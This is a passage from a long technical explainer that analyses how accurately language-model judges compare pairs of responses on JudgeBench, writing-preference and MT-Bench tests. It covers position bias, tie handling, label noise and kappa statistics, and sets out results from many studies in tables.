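| Five reward models | Scalar | 59.43% to 64.29% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, works through a problem at length before it answers, and users can set how much effort it spends. It scored 70.57% at low effort, 76.57% at medium and 80.86% at high. The model and the prompt were the same each time, so the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement.

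With 350 pairs, small differences in this table may be due to luck. When the researchers enlarged the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770, the scores of six models moved by up to 4.3 percentage points, but their order stayed the same.

### Why some judges score below 50%

Most of the fine-tuned judges scored well below 50%. A judge that guesses also scores below 50% if its verdict sometimes changes with the order of the answers, so these scores don't show that the judges preferred wrong answers. If the verdict changes on a share f of pairs, the guessing judge gets no credit for those pairs and gets half of the rest right on average, for a score of (1 − f)/2.

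The table compares each of six fine-tuned judges with a guesser that contradicts itself as often as that judge does. The figures are exact for the Skywork critics, which never returned a tie or an unreadable answer, and approximate for the others.

| Judge | Changed its verdict | Matching guesser | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 59.71% | 20.1% | 25.14% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 54.57% | 22.7% | 26.86% |
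| Prometheus2-7b | 52.29% | 23.9% | 34.86% |
| Auto-J | 43.71% | 28.1% | 36.57% |
| Skywork 8B | 18.86% | 40.6% | 53.43% |
| Skywork 70B | 18.29% | 40.9% | 57.43% |

All six did better than the matching guesser, though JudgeLM's margins over it were only four or five points, which is between two and three standard errors. PandaLM's very low score has another cause, since most of its verdicts were ties.

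The test was harder for PandaLM and JudgeLM because they can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the two responses together often exceeded that. The researchers cut off the beginning of each response to keep its final answer, so these judges sometimes had to compare two conclusions without the full arguments for them.

The scoring rule also favors reward models over judges that answer in words. A scalar reward model can't give contradictory verdicts on a pair, so its chance level is 50%. Skywork's 8B reward model scored 62.29%, about nine points above the Skywork judge built on the same base model. But averaged over single verdicts, the judge was right 53.43% + 18.86%/2 = 62.9% of the time. The two were about equally good at identifying the correct response, and the gap in their scores came from the judge's contradictory verdicts.

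### Solving a problem and judging its answers

Checking an answer seems easier than producing one, especially when one of the answers shown is correct. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions themselves.

If a judge could solve a fraction s of the questions, always judged those pairs correctly, and guessed at random for each verdict on the rest, its both-order score would be s + (1 − s)/4. The last column shows this prediction.

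| Model | Solved the question | Judged the pair | Predicted judging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57% | 64.29% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.71% | 56.86% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.57% | 56.57% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29% | 47.14% | 55.2% |

The four models ranked in the same order as solvers and as judges. That is too few models to establish a general rule, but the result fits the large gains that o3-mini made with more reasoning.

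All four judges scored 8 to 12 points below the prediction, even though it already assumes that they guess at random on questions they can't solve. One likely reason is that they don't always guess on those questions. If a judge reaches a wrong answer that matches the incorrect response, it will confidently choose that response.

Whether models were better at solving problems or judging pairs varied by subject. On coding tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.10% of the problems but judged only 64.29% of the pairs correctly, and the other three models were also better at solving than judging. In mathematics, all four were better at judging, and GPT-4o scored 58.93% for solving and 75.00% for judging. Tan and colleagues suggest that errors in mathematical arguments are easier to spot than errors in code. The differences for individual models are uncertain because there are only 42 coding pairs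 and 56 mathematics pairs.

### How the choice of pairs affects the scores

JudgeBench isn't a random sample of hard questions. It keeps only those that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. If a model has probability q of answering a question correctly, five independent attempts produce a mixture with probability

1 − q⁵ − (1 − q)⁵.

If GPT-4o has probability q of answering a question correctly, five independent answers will include both right and wrong ones 94% of the time when q is 0.5, 41% when q is 0.9 and 5% when q is 0.99. GPT-4o gave mixed answers to 347 of 1,400 exam questions. Keeping only those questions favors ones near the limit of its ability, so its low score on the resulting pairs doesn't measure how well it judges ordinary pairs.

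The researchers repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the responses, which gave 270 pairs. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Claude therefore scored almost 8 points higher than GPT-4o on GPT-4o's pairs but 9 points lower on Claude's, so the two judges' ranking depended on which model had written the responses.

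Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest score of three judges on these pairs. They consider this consistent with self-preference, a tendency of models to favor their own writing. That explanation is doubtful here because Claude wrote both responses in every pair, so favoring its own writing would not lead it to choose the wrong one. The selection of questions is a better explanation, since Claude itself answered these questions unreliably.

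Choosing pairs by judges' errors has a similar effect. For *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o expand known correct answers and write a second version of each with one planted error. Most of their seven judges scored above 90% on most measures over the full set of 2,092 pairs. To separate the judges better, they made two harder sets. One contains 245 pairs on which at least one of the seven judges had failed. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the two responses in each of 139 pairs harder to tell apart, without using any judge's mistakes. The table gives both-order accuracy for six of the judges.

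| Judge | Pairs selected by judges' errors | Pairs made harder independently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.8% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.4% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 71.2% |

Weak judges make the most mistakes, so they contributed most of the pairs in the first set. Their low scores on that set partly reflect the same errors that put the pairs in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors and scored higher on the first set than on the second, which was independent. The gap between the best and worst judges was 71 points on the first set and 32 on the second. The sets also differ in how their texts were written, so selection may not explain the whole change in the gap.

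In the independent set, these judges also often miss that an answer leaves out a qualification it needs. On the 30 pairs where the worse answer has this error, accuracy for single verdicts ranged from 33.3% to 56.7%, and no judge was clearly above the 50% chance level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate judge on the whole set, scored 36.7% on these pairs.

Selecting the hardest pairs can also increase the share of wrong labels. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations about reference documents and planted a flaw in one turn of one conversation in each pair. A judge has to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven kinds of flaw it contains. For five-turn conversations, random guessing would get all three right 1.4% of the time (1 in 2 × 5 × 7 = 70).

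Tang and colleagues tested 21 judges and rated the difficulty of each pair by which judges got it right. A check by human annotators and a separate fine-tuning experiment both showed that many of the pairs rated hardest had unreliable labels, so the researchers removed the hardest pairs. When every strong judge gets a pair wrong, the reference answer itself may be wrong.

### Newer judges on JudgeBench

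Norman and colleagues tested 21 models in March and April 2026 on JudgeBench, RewardBench and MT-Bench, collecting about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. On JudgeBench, the rate of agreement with the correct label was 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 81.2% for GPT-5.4 and 66.7% for GPT-4o.

These scores come from one verdict per pair, so the chance level is 50%. Requiring correct verdicts in both orders would barely change the best models' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each changed their verdict on only about 2% of pairs when the order was swapped, so their scores would fall by about one point.

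The rule matters much more for GPT-4o, and is probably the main reason it scored 66.7% here but 50.86% or 56.57% in the original study. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same 350 pairs in both orders, it scored 51.1%. If the two 2026 studies had used the same judge in every other respect, the difference between their scores would imply that GPT-4o changed its verdict on 2 × (66.7% − 51.1%) = 31% of pairs when the order was swapped. Judging from Li and colleagues' single-verdict accuracies for GPT-4o, about 61% on knowledge and 63% on reasoning, the rate appears closer to 20%. A judge that guessed, but changed its verdict at those two rates, would score about 34% and 40% respectively, so GPT-4o's 51% was well above chance.

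The model version may also contribute. Song and colleagues used the prompt that makes a judge write its own answer first, and they counted every tie as an error. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.29%, and the November 2024 version scored 61.71%. Norman and colleagues requested GPT-4o without specifying a dated version.

The treatment of ties makes a large difference to some models' scores. Claude 3 Haiku scored 33.14% in the original study, which counted a pair as correct if the model gave one correct verdict and one tie, but 16.00% under Song and colleagues' stricter rule. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by less than two percentage points.

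The next table compares the two 2026 studies on the models they share.

| Model | One verdict per pair (Norman and colleagues) | Both orders correct (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 36.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 86.8% |

The two Gemini models scored higher under the harder both-order rule, so the studies must also have differed in some other way. Norman and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of internal reasoning and turned reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which probably lowered both models' scores. They also turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4. It scored 81.2% with a single verdict, almost the same as o3-mini's 80.86% under the harder rule a year or more earlier, but that score may be a poor guide to how well GPT-5.4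 judges when it is allowed to reason.

The scores above 95% suggest that few of JudgeBench's labels are wrong, since a judge would have to make the same mistakes to agree with the wrong ones. They also show that the best models have little room left to improve on the benchmark. However, its questions have been public since 2024, so some newer models may have seen them in training.

Good results on JudgeBench don't guarantee good results on pairs designed to mislead. JudgeBench-Pro is a set of 1,178 pairs with features added to trigger judges' biases. Li and colleagues found that both-order accuracy fell from 86.8% on JudgeBench to 71.4% on JudgeBench-Pro for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 66.4% to 15.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 51.1% to 11.0% for GPT-4o. On knowledge questions, only 22.9% of GPT-4o's single verdicts were correct. GPT-4o tended to prefer the wrong answers on these questions, since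 contradictory verdicts alone would have left it at the chance level of 50%.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues found that Cohen's kappa was much lower than raw agreement for every judge. The gap averaged 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, and its variation between benchmarks to how the labels are distributed.

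With two equally common labels, kappa is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement, so chance alone would produce a gap of 1 − p_o between raw agreement and kappa. With three equally common labels, the gap would be half as large. The table shows the gaps these formulas give for the average raw agreement of the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Gap expected from chance | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
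| RewardBench, two labels | 91.2% | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |
| JudgeBench, two labels | 79.1% | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
| MT-Bench, three labels | 83.1% | 8.5 points | 38.6 points |

Chance accounts for most of the gap on RewardBench and JudgeBench, but less than a quarter of it on MT-Bench. The gap is larger on JudgeBench than on RewardBench simply because the judges made more errors there. Norman and colleagues say that a balanced set of labels raises chance agreement, but three balanced labels produce less chance agreement than two.

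Most of the rest probably comes from the pairs that human raters called ties, which only kappa appears to include. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 had 84.8% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.489. Both figures would result if people called about 18% of pairs ties, the judge never did, and the other two labels were equally common. Its agreement over all pairs would then be about 70%, and the low kappa would mainly reflect its failure to recognize ties rather than near-chance choices between better and worse responses.

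The JudgeBench figures also contain a discrepancy, even though none of its correct labels are ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). If each model's two figures came from the same verdicts, chance agreement would have to be 77% for Gemini and 65% for Claude. Those rates can't differ that much, because both models almost always matched the labels and so must have chosen the first response about equally often.

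One explanation is that raw agreement also left out pairs on which the judge called a tie or gave no usable verdict. If so, with balanced labels, the kappas would mean that Gemini judged about 92% of all 350 pairs correctly and Claude about 94%. Both scores would still be excellent, but Claude would rank above Gemini, the reverse of their order by raw agreement.

### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

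Norman and colleagues also ranked the judges by kappa on each benchmark, and 11 of the 21 moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fourth on RewardBench.

MT-Bench barely separates the judges, so these changes are less dramatic than they look. Seventeen of the judges had raw agreement between 82.5% and 85.1%, each with a standard error of close to one point. Llama's fifth place on MT-Bench was therefore weak evidence that it was one of the best judges. It was one point behind the best judge there and 30 points behind on JudgeBench.

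The benchmarks also test different abilities. A judge can learn which chatbot responses people tend to like without being able to solve the logic puzzles and mathematics problems in JudgeBench. GPT-4o's raw agreement was 83.2% on MT-Bench and 88.3% on RewardBench but 66.7% on JudgeBench, so no single figure describes its accuracy. Someone choosing a judge for difficult technical answers would learn more from its JudgeBench score, but would also need to know whether the test allowed it to reason.

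### When the judge can't work out the answer

A capable enough model can work out the correct answers in JudgeBench from the questions. In other cases, the right answer can be checked only by measurement. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings*, Claude Opus 5.5, at high effort, compared molecules on solubility, inhibition of a CYP enzyme (one of a family that breaks down drugs) and activity at the dopamine D2 receptor. Laboratory measurements supplied the correct answers.

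The researchers grouped the pairs by how far apart the two measurements were, in standard deviations of that property across the dataset. Claude's accuracy rose from near chance to about 65% as the difference grew, and the trend was similar for all three properties.

These pairs were probably harder than average because of how they were selected. Claude was part of a system that searches for promising molecules in rounds. Computer models that need little computation first compare many pairs. The system then sends a limited number to a stronger judge, favoring those for which another verdict should be most informative. These tend to be pairs it expects to be close. If their measured values turn out to be far apart, the earlier estimates were misleading, and the molecules may well be unusual. Claude might do better on randomly chosen pairs with equally large differences.

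In a separate test, the simple models got about 60% of pairs right at the start and 68% by the ninth round, after training on new measurements. They aren't necessarily better judges than Claude, because they compared a broader set of pairs. But the results show that Claude's general knowledge of chemistry gave it no overwhelming advantage over simple models with relevant data.

The weak accuracy on distant pairs matters more than the near-chance accuracy on close ones because, as Brocai and Becker argue, pairs with large differences largely determine how accurate a ranking is. But even verdicts like Claude's can be useful if a system combines them carefully. On a measure of how quickly a search finds the ten best molecules, the system scored 0.105 with Claude as the stronger judge. It scored 0.162 with a simulated judge that was right 75% of the time, while two older methods scored 0.093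 and 0.092 with the same simulated judge.

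## Tests against human preferences

No program can check which of two stories or chat replies is better, so tests of these texts compare a judge's choices with people's. In the best-known test, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. On pairs of creative writing, many judges score only a little above 50%.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The questions ranged from travel writing to mathematics. The models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as a chat assistant. Fifty-eight raters, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, cast about 3,000 votes. They were asked to call ties sparingly and could skip up to five questions if unsure.

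GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. The table gives agreement on the first round of each conversation, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| | Ties included (chance level 33%) | Ties left out (chance level 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |

The claim of more than 80% agreement comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out the comparisons that GPT-4 or the person called a tie. These make up over a third of all comparisons, and the published figures imply that GPT-4 and the person both called a tie in only about a third of them. Two people agreed on ties no more often than GPT-4 and a person did.

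The results support the claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. When ties are excluded, GPT-4's four-point lead is just under two standard errors. In the second round, with ties included, two people agreed more often (67%) than GPT-4 and a person did (66%).

GPT-4 also had little room to do better, because no judge could have matched more than about 90% of individual votes when ties were left out.

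The 85% average would have been lower if the models being compared had been more evenly matched. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of response pairs when the two models had similar win rates, and on nearly all pairs when one model was far better.

Leaving out ties can also make an inconsistent judge look better than it is, because its contradictory verdicts aren't counted. Zheng and colleagues compared three judges with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with 87% of the votes and an early version of Claude with 84%, but those figures cover 1,944 comparisons for GPT-4 and only 1,475 for Claude. As a share of all comparisons, GPT-4 picked the voter's winner 55% of the time and Claude 40%.

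### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of pairs meant to differ in creativity, style and emotional effect but not in correctness. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs covering 51 kinds of writing, from fairy tales to product reviews. One task is to write a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, which the family now uses as a cupboard.

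Twenty language models wrote five responses to each request. Automated screening removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the researchers found no other large difference, such as in length.

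The prompted judges compared the two responses directly. The chance level is 50% for them and for the scalar reward models.

| Kind of judge | Models | Average | English scores | Chinese scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 14 | 53.9% | 46.4% to 68.7% | 42.0% to 62.7% |
| Scalar reward model | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% | 51.2% to 55.6% |
| Generative reward model | 3 | 64.6% | 56.8% to 81.8% | 50.3% to 73.3% |

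Ying and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that prompted judges and scalar reward models are statistically indistinguishable from random guessing. The results also don't support their conclusion that judging creative writing well probably requires a model to reason before it answers.

The 53.9% is an average over 14 judges whose scores varied widely, so it is a poor guide to how any one of them did. With the two languages combined, eight judges scored more than two standard errors above 50%, two scored more than two standard errors below it, and four were in between. Doubao-1.5-Pro scored highest, at about 67%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 46%. The standard deviation of the 14 scores was about 6 points, compared with about 1.2 points if every judge had been guessing on the 1,800 pairs.

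The average shows that someone who picked one of these models without testing it would probably get a poor judge of creative writing, but not that language models can't judge creative writing. A different list of models would change the average, and six of the 14 judges on this one come from one company, ByteDance.

The scalar reward models also differed. In English, RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6%, far above chance, while AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B both scored 46.8%. The last two also have the same English scores in seven of eight genres and the same standard deviation. Two unrelated models would almost never produce this, so one row is probably a copying error. Ying and colleagues use the Skywork model's low score as evidence that larger reward models are no better, but that comparison depends partly on a row that may be wrong.

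The 81.8% accuracy credited to generative reward models as a group is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative reward models also write out their reasoning before judging, but they scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, so reasoning alone can't explain the high score. o3 also reasons at length, and it had the lowest score among the prompted judges.

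The study also reports extreme differences between genres, with scores from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both scores are for Chinese poetry, and they match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11. The standard error on 11 pairs is 15 points, so luck could explain much of the difference. Luck is less likely to explain the low scores on English scriptwriting. That genre seems to have only 23 pairs, but 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on them, which suggests that the judges shared a liking for something the annotators disliked.

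The preferred English responses are also longer, averaging 1,450 words against 840 for the rejected ones, although the medians are closer, at about 962 and 792. A judge that always chose the longer text might beat 50%, and its score would be a useful baseline to compare with the 81.8%. The annotators' guidelines also covered coherence and following the request, so the labels reflect more than taste.

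### Newer judges on the same pairs

Ying and colleagues describe one verdict per pair and don't mention swapping or shuffling the responses, so position bias could have raised or lowered a judge's score. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) retested 263 of the pairs and avoided this problem by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the two results. Chance is still 50%, and the standard error of each score is at most 3.1 points. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how often each judge was right on the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders.

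| Judge | Accuracy | Changed its verdict after a swap | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 63.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 43.0% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
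| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar accuracy for different reasons. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on most pairs, but it agreed with the annotators on 72 of the 100 where its verdicts were consistent. Kimi was rarely inconsistent, but its consistent verdicts matched the annotators' only 56.6% of the time, so fixing its position bias would hardly raise its score.

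Text length doesn't seem to explain the low scores either. Four of the stronger judges did no worse on the longest pairs than on the shortest, and some did better.

The same researchers tested these judges on 90 pairs of medical review articles, comparing their choices with expert opinions about which article offered more insight. Accuracy ranged from 41.1% to 56.7%, with a standard error of up to 5.3 points, so no judge was clearly above chance.

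### Arguments and short stories

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used a much larger dataset of 13,952 comparisons between arguments from 20 debates. Crowdworkers had chosen the better argument or called a tie on each of three criteria: logic, persuasiveness and helpfulness in resolving a disagreement. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged the same pairs. The researchers ran each model three times with each of three prompts and took the majority verdict.

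The best result was 52.9%, from Llama-70B with a prompt that included three example judgments from the same debate. Random guessing scored 35.8% in the study (the expected figure is 33.3%), but always giving the crowdworkers' most common label, without using the arguments at all, scored about 47%. Llama-70B beat that by only six points, though with this many comparisons luck can't explain the gap. Crowdworkers seem to have called a tie on roughly one pair in eight. If Llama-70B never called a tie, it picked the crowdworker's winner on about 61% of the other pairs.

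Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B, which they call moderate agreement. However, random guessing scores 0.286 under their calculation, compared with about zero under an ordinary kappa. If the model used the three labels as often as the crowdworkers did, its ordinary kappa would be about 0.22.

Some models agreed with each other much more than with the crowdworkers. Using the same kind of prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same verdict as Llama-70B on 71.6% of comparisons, but matched the crowdworkers on only 49.6%.

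A much smaller study, *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), compared stories written from complete instructions with stories written as the instructions arrived one at a time. The instructions might require an exact phrase, a second-person narrator or a particular ending. For 30 pairs of stories, one human reviewer and one language model each judged which story followed the instructions better and which was better written. Each could also call a tie.

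The two raters agreed on 19 of the 30 pairs (63.3%) about following instructions and on 12 (40.0%) about quality. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when raters differ only in how strongly they prefer a story, was 0.544 for following instructions and 0.078 for quality. Chance agreement is 33% if both raters choose each story and "tie" equally often, and 50% if they never choose "tie", so the quality result is consistent with guessing. But each percentage has a standard error of about nine points, and the raters agreed on only seven more pairs about following instructions than about quality.

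The model was fairly consistent about quality, giving the same verdict on 83.3% of pairs when their order was swapped, so its low agreement with the reviewers on quality was not mainly due to random verdicts. For following instructions, it gave the same verdict on 76.7% of pairs.

### What a low score means when people disagree

A judge may score 54% because it often picks texts that most readers would like less. It may also judge well but score 54% because the labels contain little information about what most readers would prefer.

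Suppose a judge picks the text that most readers would prefer with probability a, the label does so with probability ℓ, and their errors are independent. The judge and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = aℓ + (1 − a)(1 − ℓ).

A judge with a = 0.54 scores 54% against perfect labels. A judge with a = 0.7 also scores 54% if only 60% of the labels are right, because 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. A reader can't distinguish these two judges from the score alone.

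There is good evidence that labels for writing often carry little signal. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures from earlier studies of human agreement. Experts who applied pass-or-fail tests of story craft had kappas between 0.27 and 0.39, and seven people who rated the quality of arguments had an alpha of at most 0.22. Only one crowdworker labeled each pair in Ocampo and colleagues' dataset, so human agreement can't be measured there. If those crowdworkers disagreed as much as the people who rated arguments, even an excellent judge would have scored poorly.

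Singh and colleagues also had three people rate 100 stories from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.04 and 0.23, depending on the quality they were rating, and was lowest for originality. Averaging several raters removes some of this noise. If one rater has reliability α, the average of k raters has reliability

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α),

and a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average is the square root of this number. For story structure, α was 0.20, which gives a limit of about 0.66. The automated scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the averaged ratings, so they were already close to the limit. The limit is only a rough guide, because alpha also counts differences in strictness between raters as disagreement. For originality the automated scores exceeded it, with 0.44 against 0.32. Still, a judge that looks useless against one reader's opinion can do quite well against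 the average of three.

WritingPreferenceBench uses three annotators per pair and requires two to agree, but random scoring would often meet this requirement. If three people gave each response a random score from 0 to 3, at least two would prefer the same response on 63% of pairs. The required one-point gap would remove many of these pairs, but not all. The share of pairs on which all three annotators agreed would be more informative. Ying and colleagues measured agreement during training but do not report the figure.

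Noisy labels can't fully explain the judges' low scores on this benchmark, however. Under the formula above, a judge's expected score can't exceed the share of labels that are right. The best prompted judge scored 68.7% in English, so at least about 69% of the English labels should be right. The average prompted judge scored 55.5% in English, and with labels that good, its true accuracy would be at most 65%. If the 81.8% is sound, at least 82% of the labels are right and the average judge's true accuracy is at most 59%.

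These limits could be wrong if position bias affected the original scores. The retest by Chen, Dong and colleagues doesn't have that problem. Its best judge scored more than four standard errors above chance, so the labels contain some signal.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) offers clearer evidence that judges can lack taste. When experts compared literature reviews written by AI agents, they agreed with each other 86.1% of the time on overall usefulness. Two language models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those where they matched the experts poorly. The paper attributes the models' agreement to a shared preference for fluent, well-formatted text over sound use of sources and original ideas. The experts' high agreement makes noisy labels an unlikely alternative explanation. Agreement between models wouldn't be enough to rule that out, because two good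 judges would also agree with each other more than with noisy labels.

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement can also reflect real differences in taste. In the study, 28 creative professionals made 5,940 pairwise comparisons of AI-generated images, videos and web designs, and rated each item. They agreed more about whether a design followed the request than about how appealing it looked. Among technically competent designs, their rankings depended increasingly on personal preference.

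If the same is true of writing, collecting more votes won't always reveal a single right answer. When readers split 60 to 40 over two stories, a judge that picks the more popular one still disagrees with 40% of them. To agree with more of them, it would need information about each reader it was judging for.

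## Experiments that swap the order of responses

In a swap experiment, a researcher records a judge's verdict on a pair of responses, then sends the same request with the responses in the opposite order. The question, the instructions and both texts stay the same, so a change of verdict can't reflect a change in quality. Differences in taste can't explain it either, though they can explain why a judge disagrees with people. The experiment takes little work to run because nobody needs to know which response is better.

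A judge may also change its verdict at random, even when the request stays the same. A careful experiment therefore also repeats some requests without swapping the responses, and compares how often the verdict changes with and without the swap.

### The first experiments

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare pairs of answers to 80 questions. One answer always came from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, and the other from either ChatGPT or Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order of the responses affect the judgment.

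| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

The instruction didn't work. GPT-4 tended to favor the first response and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as the judge, the order alone decided whether Vicuna looked far better or far worse than its opponent. GPT-4's verdicts were much more stable when Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca, probably because those answers differed more in quality. Its verdicts changed often when its own scores for the two answers were within a point of each other (on a scale of 1 to 10), and rarely when the gap was three points or more.

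Three of the researchers also labeled each Vicuna–ChatGPT pair as a win, a tie or a loss. When GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged each pair once, with the responses in random order, GPT-4 matched the majority label 52.7% of the time (kappa 0.24) and ChatGPT 44.4% (kappa 0.06). Chance agreement, calculated from the kappas, would be about 38% for GPT-4 and 41% for ChatGPT, so ChatGPT was barely better than chance.

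G-Eval later scored 45% on these FairEval pairs. The 62.5% reported for GPT-4 alongside that score also appears in the original study, where it is an accuracy over three labels. G-Eval's 45% is therefore probably a three-way accuracy too, which would put it only a few points above chance.

In the same year, Zheng and colleagues gave judges two similar answers to each question, and most of the judges favored the first. The test was deliberately hard, because similar answers differ in little besides position.

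### Fifteen judges and 22 tasks

The largest early study is *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024). It covers 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 judgments. On eight tasks from MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's and had to pick a winner. On the other 14 tasks, from the software development benchmark DevBench, they compared the work of ten models with human work and could call a tie.

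The researchers also sent a sample of requests three times each without changing the order of the responses. They report how often the verdicts matched the judge's most common verdict on the same request. The repeat flip rate is one minus that figure. If one of the three verdicts differs from the other two, one verdict in three counts as a flip, but two of the three possible pairs of verdicts disagree. The rate at which two identical requests get different verdicts is therefore at most twice the repeat flip rate. The table uses this limit to estimate how many verdict changes random variation could cause.

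| Judge | MT-Bench, same order | MT-Bench, swapped | DevBench, same order | DevBench, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | about 0% | 24% | 4% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 30% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% | 20% | 77% |

For every judge in the table, swapping the order changed the verdict at least roughly twice as often as repeating the request did. The comparison is approximate because the repeated requests covered only some of the questions and models. It still supports Shi and colleagues' conclusion that position bias is not just random variation, although random variation may account for a sizeable share of some judges' changes.

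The direction of the bias also varied. On a scale from −1 (always the first response) to 1 (always the second), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, while GPT-4 scored 0.02 and −0.13. Claude 3 Haiku favored the second response on both, but much more strongly on DevBench (0.75, compared with 0.18 on MT-Bench). The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, prompts and treatment of ties, so it is unclear from this study which of these caused the changes.

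Shi and colleagues found that position bias depended most on the difference in quality between the responses and had little to do with length. Judges changed their verdicts most often when the two models were evenly matched.

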